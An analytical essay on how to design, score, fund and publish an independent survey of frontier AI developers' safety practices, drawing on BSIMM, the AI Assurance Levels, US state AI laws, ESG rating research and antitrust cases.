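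Blinding would be much harder. Every qualified interviewer has read about OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably has opinions about them. A partial remedy is to have a second assessor mark the interview notes with names removed, reading all the companies' notes on one activity, in random order, before moving to the next. The second assessor would still recognise some companies from details of their models, but a company's general reputation would be less likely to influence every mark.

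Hiding the survey's purpose from the companies would be impractical and unwise, because their lawyers would want to know it before letting anyone in, and a company that discovered a deception would not take part again. Assessors can avoid reading out the conditions for each activity during the first interviews, but readers need those conditions in the published results, so the companies will know them by the second year.

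Repeating the interviews would work well in a survey of five companies, and would matter more than in a survey of hundreds, where errors partly average out. Five companies are too few for a meaningful correlation between the total scores from two rounds. But if each company is marked on 40 activities, two independent rounds would give 200 pairs of marks to compare, and an assessor could follow up each disagreement.

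The survey's statistical correction for interviewers who mark generously would not work here, because no assessor could visit 50 frontier developers. Each assessor should therefore visit every company. Otherwise, if one assessor visited only Google DeepMind and another only Meta, nobody could tell whether a difference in marks came from the companies or the assessors.

### How much assurance a survey gives

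Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an outside audit of a developer. They define an audit as using non-public information to check a company's claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
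| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and interviews across several departments | Sloppiness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
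| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 was not yet feasible, but the paper said it might become so in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It described its cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became normal. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends, but not about its account of what each level can detect.

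A survey run like BSIMM would fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It takes about a month per firm, like a short AAL-1 audit, but its interviews across departments would reveal more about the organisation than AAL-1, which concentrates on one system. The results would still depend on what staff said unless assessors checked it. Checking records for a random sample of activities would bring the organisational side close to AAL-2, where auditors compare policies with release checklists and records of decisions. The survey would still lack the technical side of AAL-2, such as repeating some of the company's own tests.

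Even with those records, the survey could miss a company that set out to deceive its assessors. The organisers should say so next to the published counts.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. Working from a list of activities makes this mistake more likely. An auditor may find that a company's main product is well protected and miss an internal model with wider permissions. Before discussing any activity, an assessor should therefore ask for a list of all models in use, including internal ones and versions made for particular customers.

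### What the law now supplies

Three American states have passed laws that will provide some of this evidence whether or not companies volunteer it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that only Illinois requires outside audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
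| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The main duties in California and Illinois apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A survey that selects companies by model capability could include some below the revenue threshold.

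The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. These documents give an assessor dated claims to check. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

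The act also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Because the ban is not limited to official filings, it may well cover answers to a voluntary survey, which would discourage developers from exaggerating.

Incident reports will be less useful to a survey. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. An assessor would learn more from the company's own log of smaller incidents and near misses.

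The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has separate sections on transparency, reporting and disclosures by large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 72-hour reporting deadline and says large developers will have to publish safety frameworks. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, so New York could later ask for more detail.

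The audits required by SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will provide the strongest evidence. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes.

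The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. Frameworks differ, so two clean audits would not mean that two companies follow the same practices. For a survey, the more valuable parts of the report will be its detailed assessment of internal controls and its account of any material deviations. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The public cannot get the full version from the state through freedom of information requests, but a survey's assessors could ask companies to share it in confidence.

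A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow. The final act dropped this requirement.

### Whether staff can speak freely

None of these laws requires a company to let its employees talk to a survey's assessors, and employees may reasonably worry about the consequences of doing so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information.

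The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was Korbak's job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

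Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the company allows. Either account gives other employees a reason to be guarded. They can lose their jobs by misjudging what they may tell an outsider if OpenAI is right, while the researchers' account suggests that even contact that is part of someone's job can be risky.

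Whistleblower laws would not help a survey's assessor much. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. Neither list includes a survey's assessor, and the Illinois list also omits the auditors that the same act requires. California's act already requires a channel for anonymous internal reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents this as an improvement that Illinois made on California's law. An internal channel does not help an assessor who never sees the reports.

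An assessor should agree on written terms with the company before the first interview. In the agreement, the company should state which subjects staff may discuss and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. The assessor should choose whom to interview, and no manager or company lawyer should sit in. If a company refuses any of these terms, the assessor should record the refusal.

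Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because if only two people ran a test, their employer can easily guess who said that it went wrong. The assessor can reduce this risk by using interviews to learn which records to request and basing the mark on those records. In the invented example, the training logs would have shown the late change to the model, so the assessor would not have needed to quote the engineer. The assessor should request the same logs from every company so that the request does not reveal the source.

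## Scoring and publishing results for a small group of companies

BSIMM16 covers 111 organisations, while a survey of frontier developers would cover about a dozen. If four organisations refused to answer a question, the share carrying out an activity would be uncertain by 3.6 percentage points in a pool of 111, but by 44 points in a pool of nine. With so few companies, answers are also harder to keep private, and every scoring decision is a judgement about particular well-known companies.

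### Missing answers

Nine companies receive a questionnaire, five reply, and four of the five report a certain activity. A headline would probably put the share at 80%, but that covers only the companies that replied. Among all nine, the share could be as low as 4/9 (44%), if none of the silent companies does it, or as high as 8/9 (89%), if they all do. With N companies invited, r replies and y reports of the activity, the bounds are

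y/N ≤ true share ≤ (y + N − r)/N

The gap between the bounds is (N − r)/N, the share of companies that did not respond. A margin of error would not help here because it accounts for random sampling error, and this survey invited every company.

Researchers can narrow the bounds with more evidence or with an assumption.

| What the researchers know or assume | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
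| Only the five replies | 4/9 (44%) | 8/9 (89%) |
| Public documents also show that one silent company does the activity | 5/9 (56%) | 8/9 (89%) |
| They also show that a second silent company does not | 5/9 (56%) | 7/9 (78%) |
| No such documents, but silent companies do the activity no more often than the others | 4/9 (44%) | 7/9 (78%) |

The last row assumes that at most 80% of the four companies that did not answer do the activity, which means at most three of them. This is plausible, since the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey all ranked above those that did not. But their answers may have helped their ranking, and a secretive company can still do a lot of safety work. The survey should first give the bounds calculated without this assumption.

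Bounds also prevent false trends. If a sixth company replies the next year and reports that it does not do the activity, the share among respondents falls from 80% to 67%, even though no company has changed its behaviour. The bounds narrow from 44–89% to 44–78% because one more company's answer is known.

None of this corrects wrong answers. If an assessor finds that one of the four companies reporting the activity does not do it, both bounds drop by 11 percentage points. The safest and plainest way to publish the result is as counts, such as "4 yes, 1 no, 4 did not answer".

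### What a count gives away

When readers know which five companies took part, reporting that all five or none of them do an activity reveals every company's answer. If the count is four or one, the company whose answer differs from the rest can work out all the others' answers. Outsiders can do the same if that company has ever described its practice in public.

If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of doing an activity, the chance that all five do it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance that exactly four do is 41%. So for roughly three-quarters of such activities, at least one company could work out every other company's answer from the published count. The figure falls to 38% with ten companies, the size of the smallest industry groups in BSIMM9, and to practically zero with 111. AI developers also copy one another, which makes unanimous results more likely than this calculation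 implies.

Readers can learn more from comparing two counts than from either count alone. If four of five companies do an activity one year, and five of six do it after a new company joins, then the new company does it, unless one of the others has changed its practice.

One remedy is to omit any count within one of zero or the total number of companies. With five companies, the survey would publish only counts of two or three. Readers who know the rule could still guess that a blank beside a popular practice means four or five. The rule would also hide the most useful results, including the practices that nobody has adopted. Another option is to report results for broader groups of companies, but a small set soon leaves no broader groups to use. SAMM's benchmark has a privacy rule that requires each organisation to blend in with a minimum number of others. It supports breakdowns by company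 size but not yet the finer comparisons that OWASP wants, such as between similar banks in one region.

The organisers should therefore not promise anonymity. They can promise to keep interview notes, records and individual scorecards confidential, and warn each company that readers may deduce some of its marks from the counts. A company that cannot accept this for a particular activity could withhold its mark, which would count as a missing answer, but it should have to decide before the assessment. If companies could withhold marks after seeing them, they would hide the embarrassing ones, and readers would learn to treat every gap as a "no".

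### Two companies and four ways to score them

Most readers of a survey want to know which company is best. Suppose a survey lists 12 ordinary activities and 3 critical ones: protecting the model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities, and giving someone the power to stop a release. Company A does 10 of the ordinary activities and none of the critical ones. Company B does 6 of the ordinary activities and all 3 critical ones.

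| Method | Company A | Company B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 10 | 9 | A |
| Critical activities count three times | 10 | 6 + 9 = 15 | B |
| Required minimum of all three critical activities | Fails | Passes | B |
| Expert grades | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers | Unclear |

A plain count weights every activity equally, so the result depends on how finely the authors divided their list. If they had split one of the critical activities into two, B would have tied at 10.

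Explicit weights at least let readers see the judgement and argue with it. If w is the weight of a critical activity, B overtakes A when 6 + 3w is greater than 10, which is true for any weight above 1.33. Authors should publish this threshold, because it shows readers that B scores higher than A whether the weight is two or three. If the order of two companies changed between those weights, the authors should report that they cannot rank them.

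A required minimum suits practices that nothing else can replace. OWASP gives the example of three practices scored 0, 3 and 3 on SAMM's scale. Their average of 2.0 suggests a mature programme, although the zero could be in something as important as building software securely. A minimum prevents a high average from hiding the zero, but a company that does two of the three critical activities then fails just as one that does none would. If every company fails, the results don't show how they differ.

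Expert reviewers can judge how well a company does something, which a count of its activities can't show. But their grades also depend on who is on the panel. If four reviewers grade a domain, replacing one who would have given a B with one who gives a D lowers the average by half a grade point, even if the company hasn't changed. The Future of Life Institute added a reviewer, Robert Trager, to its panel for the Summer 2026 edition, so part of any change in grades since the previous edition could come from the change in the panel.

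All of these methods require a view about what matters, which a descriptive survey is supposed to avoid. The organisers should publish the counts for each activity and leave out the total. If they have to summarise a company's record, "10 of 12 ordinary, 0 of 3 critical" is nearly as short as a single score and much harder to misread. BSIMM's high-water mark would be the worst choice, since a company could earn the top score with one unusual activity.

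### Why raters disagree

Existing scorecards rate the same companies differently. In their study of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they rated only written commitments. Meta's framework described its risk modelling and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relied more on wording that left the company room to decide later. Differences in how the scorecards weighted their criteria explain little of the disagreement.

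In finance, several agencies rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which measure something much better defined, correlate at 0.99.

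To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category, and could reproduce the original ratings fairly closely. This let them divide the disagreement between any two agencies into three parts.

- Scope: one agency rates something, such as lobbying, that the other ignores. This accounted for 38% of the disagreement on average.
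- Measurement: both rate the same thing but use different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. This accounted for 56%.
- Weight: they differ on how much each category matters. This accounted for only 6%.

The agencies did disagree about which categories were most important. None of KLD's top three categories was among Moody's top three. But most of the disagreement would have remained even if all six agencies had used the same weights. The sources of disagreement also varied between agencies, which the averages don't show. Scope accounted for 68% of MSCI's disagreement with the others.

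The researchers also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. After controlling for the firm and the category, they found that the identity of the rating agency still explained 15% of the variation in category scores. This is another reason to score AI developers one activity at a time.

Berg and colleagues' results suggest that organisers should spend more time defining activities and checking evidence than debating weights, especially for governance, where the agencies agreed least, with an average correlation of 0.30. However, the results cannot show which agency was right, and weights may matter more in a short list, as they did for companies A and B.

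Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that forcing all raters to use one standard would be a mistake, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could manipulate. According to the earlier study, standardising what companies disclose is more promising. A survey of AI developers could do something similar by publishing well-defined facts that competing raters can weigh as they like.

### Private comparison or public names

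Confidential scorecards make it easier for BSIMM's participants to admit gaps, but customers, legislators and journalists cannot pressure a company over results they never see.

Naming companies publicly would be worth some loss of candour if it made them safer. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. There is little direct evidence about AI developers. Max Tegmark said that the Future of Life Institute's survey was influencing discussions inside companies, but he chairs the institute. He also pointed to a rise in participation, which doesn't show that companies have changed how they treat their models.

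Of the eight companies in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta improved its overall grade, three companies kept theirs and four received lower ones. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and extended its rewards for outside testers to catastrophic risks. European and American legal deadlines were approaching, so the index may not have influenced these changes. The four lower grades don't show that ratings are useless, because the companies might have done even worse without them, and the Institute had added two indicators, which may have affected the grades.

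A ranking puts little pressure on the leading company when its competitors are also retreating from their safety commitments, as Anthropic's result shows. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development, and the Institute urged it to reverse the change, but it kept its C+ and first place.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of any scorecard on an AI developer's conduct. The organisers should therefore favour candour and start by publishing counts and sharing each company's scorecard with it privately. They could name companies for activities that public documents already prove, since this would not make companies less candid. If they find a serious gap, they could follow a practice from software security, where researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline. A company would have to accept this rule before its assessment, and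 some would refuse.

### When the score becomes the target

Company A could raise its plain count from 10 to 12 by writing two policies in a month. Testing for dangerous capabilities might take half a year and add one point. A manager whose bonus depended on the score would write the policies, and A would extend its lead over B while still doing nothing critical. Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on ESG ratings might similarly "hit the target" but "miss the point".

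Other scoring methods would create different incentive problems. A required minimum gives companies just below it a strong reason to exaggerate and companies above it no reason to improve. Expert grades are harder to game because no company knows exactly what will earn an A, but a company can still improve its grade by describing its work more persuasively.

A company can also change the standard by which others judge it. xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them. xAI may not have removed the thresholds for that reason, but a rater who read only the final framework would not have seen that a model had exceeded them.

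Targets also cause a problem for a descriptive survey, because companies may adopt activities just to be counted. The organisers could test for this by having assessors secretly record some activities that are not on the published list. Suppose six companies are each assessed on ten published and ten unpublished activities, with one mark per activity, so that each set has 60 possible marks. If the companies' combined total rose over a year from 30 to 45 on the published set but only from 30 to 33 on the unpublished set, the survey probably influenced what they did. If the unpublished total fell, companies might be taking staff away from useful work that earns no credit. With so few companies, either result would only be a hint, and assessors would need to check whether the new activities were more than paperwork.

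### Who should run the survey, and who should pay

BSIMM's owner charges firms for assessments. With 111 clients of equal size, losing one would cost it 0.9% of its assessment income. With only nine, losing one would cost it 11%, and losing Google or OpenAI would also make the survey much less useful. Every client would therefore have some power over its assessor.

Companies pay the agencies that rate their credit, which can lead them to shop around for a favourable rating. Berg and colleagues note that investors pay for ESG ratings instead. This removes the agencies' temptation to please the companies they rate, but the agencies still disagree with each other.

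SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, which then came third of twelve in SaferAI's own study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously. Readers could not make this check if the evidence were confidential, so assessors in such a survey should not be allowed to advise the companies they assess.

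The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has useful contacts but would be a poor choice of assessor. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the companies would in effect be assessing themselves. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A government institute would be more independent, but companies might hesitate to admit gaps in their safety practices to a government that can regulate them. Companies may also expect a campaigning group to use their answers against them.

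The best host would be a university or a research non-profit with no products to sell and no campaign to run. Foundations could fund the work, or developers could pay equal fees into a common fund several years in advance, so that no company could punish a bad result by withdrawing its money. Brundage and colleagues put the low end for a basic audit at $300,000, so nine assessments at that price would cost $2.7 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 0.06% of it as its share.

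### What competitors may share

A survey that collects information from rival companies and shares some of it among them can break competition law. In 2023 the US government sued Agri Stats, which ran a benchmarking service for meat processors. Agri Stats collected figures on prices, costs and output, audited them, and sent each processor reports comparing it with named competitors. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains a proposed settlement, alleges that processors used the reports to find products whose prices they could raise. The government's economist found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% when pork processors stopped taking part.

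The service looks uncomfortably like BSIMM. Both use common categories and a trusted outside assessor, and both compare companies with their peers. They differ mainly in what the companies share. The table compares the features that the department considers risky with those of a survey of AI developers.

| Risky feature | At Agri Stats | In a survey of AI developers | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
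| Sensitive | Prices, costs and output | Mostly safety practices, but test dates could reveal release plans | Leave out launch dates, budgets and computing capacity |
| Granular | Figures for each company and plant | Counts, which can reveal one company's answer | Give separate counts only for groups of five or more |
| Recent | Weekly reports on the previous week | Practices over the past year | Cover only models that companies have already released |
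| Reliable | Audited data | Evidence that assessors have checked | None, since checking is the purpose of the survey |
| One-sided | Only processors could buy the reports | Depends on who sees the results | Publish the counts to everyone at once |

The settlement would require many of Agri Stats' statistics to combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70% of the data. It would also bar the company from revealing who took part or how a processor ranked. These terms would bind only Agri Stats, but they help show what worries the Justice Department. A survey of frontier developers could not meet all of them, because everyone would know who took part.

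The last row of the table raises a problem for private benchmarking. When the Justice Department announced the settlement, it said it is "a significant red flag" if companies share information with close competitors that they consider too sensitive for the wider market. Publishing the counts removes most of this concern. Companies should not see one another's scorecards, and the organisers should be wary of private meetings where participants exchange information.

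The department also warns that sharing efficient methods can discourage innovation, because rivals quickly copy them. Safety practices are shared largely so that other companies will copy them, though a company might invest less in a new safeguard if it could not keep the commercial benefit.

American law gives little specific guidance on information sharing between competitors. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that it had also withdrawn health-care policies that protected some kinds of information sharing. In February 2026 the government began asking for public comments on new guidance. According to Just Security, the head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that its members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect rivals copying their models. A bill introduced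 in July would protect companies that share information in good faith solely to address certain severe AI risks. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop the proposal, and they have a stake in presenting current law as an obstacle.

Coordinated delay is a far riskier subject under antitrust law than safety practices. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration responded dismissively to the companies' request for an exemption.

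An independent survey of past safety practices is probably much safer legally than an agreement about future releases, but its organisers should take legal advice in every country where participants operate. They should also avoid asking whether a company would delay its next model if its rivals did the same. If a survey reported that five of six developers would, each company would learn what its rivals were willing to do, and a plaintiff could present the result as a step towards an agreement. Assessors can instead record whether a company has ever delayed a release for safety reasons, and who made the decision.
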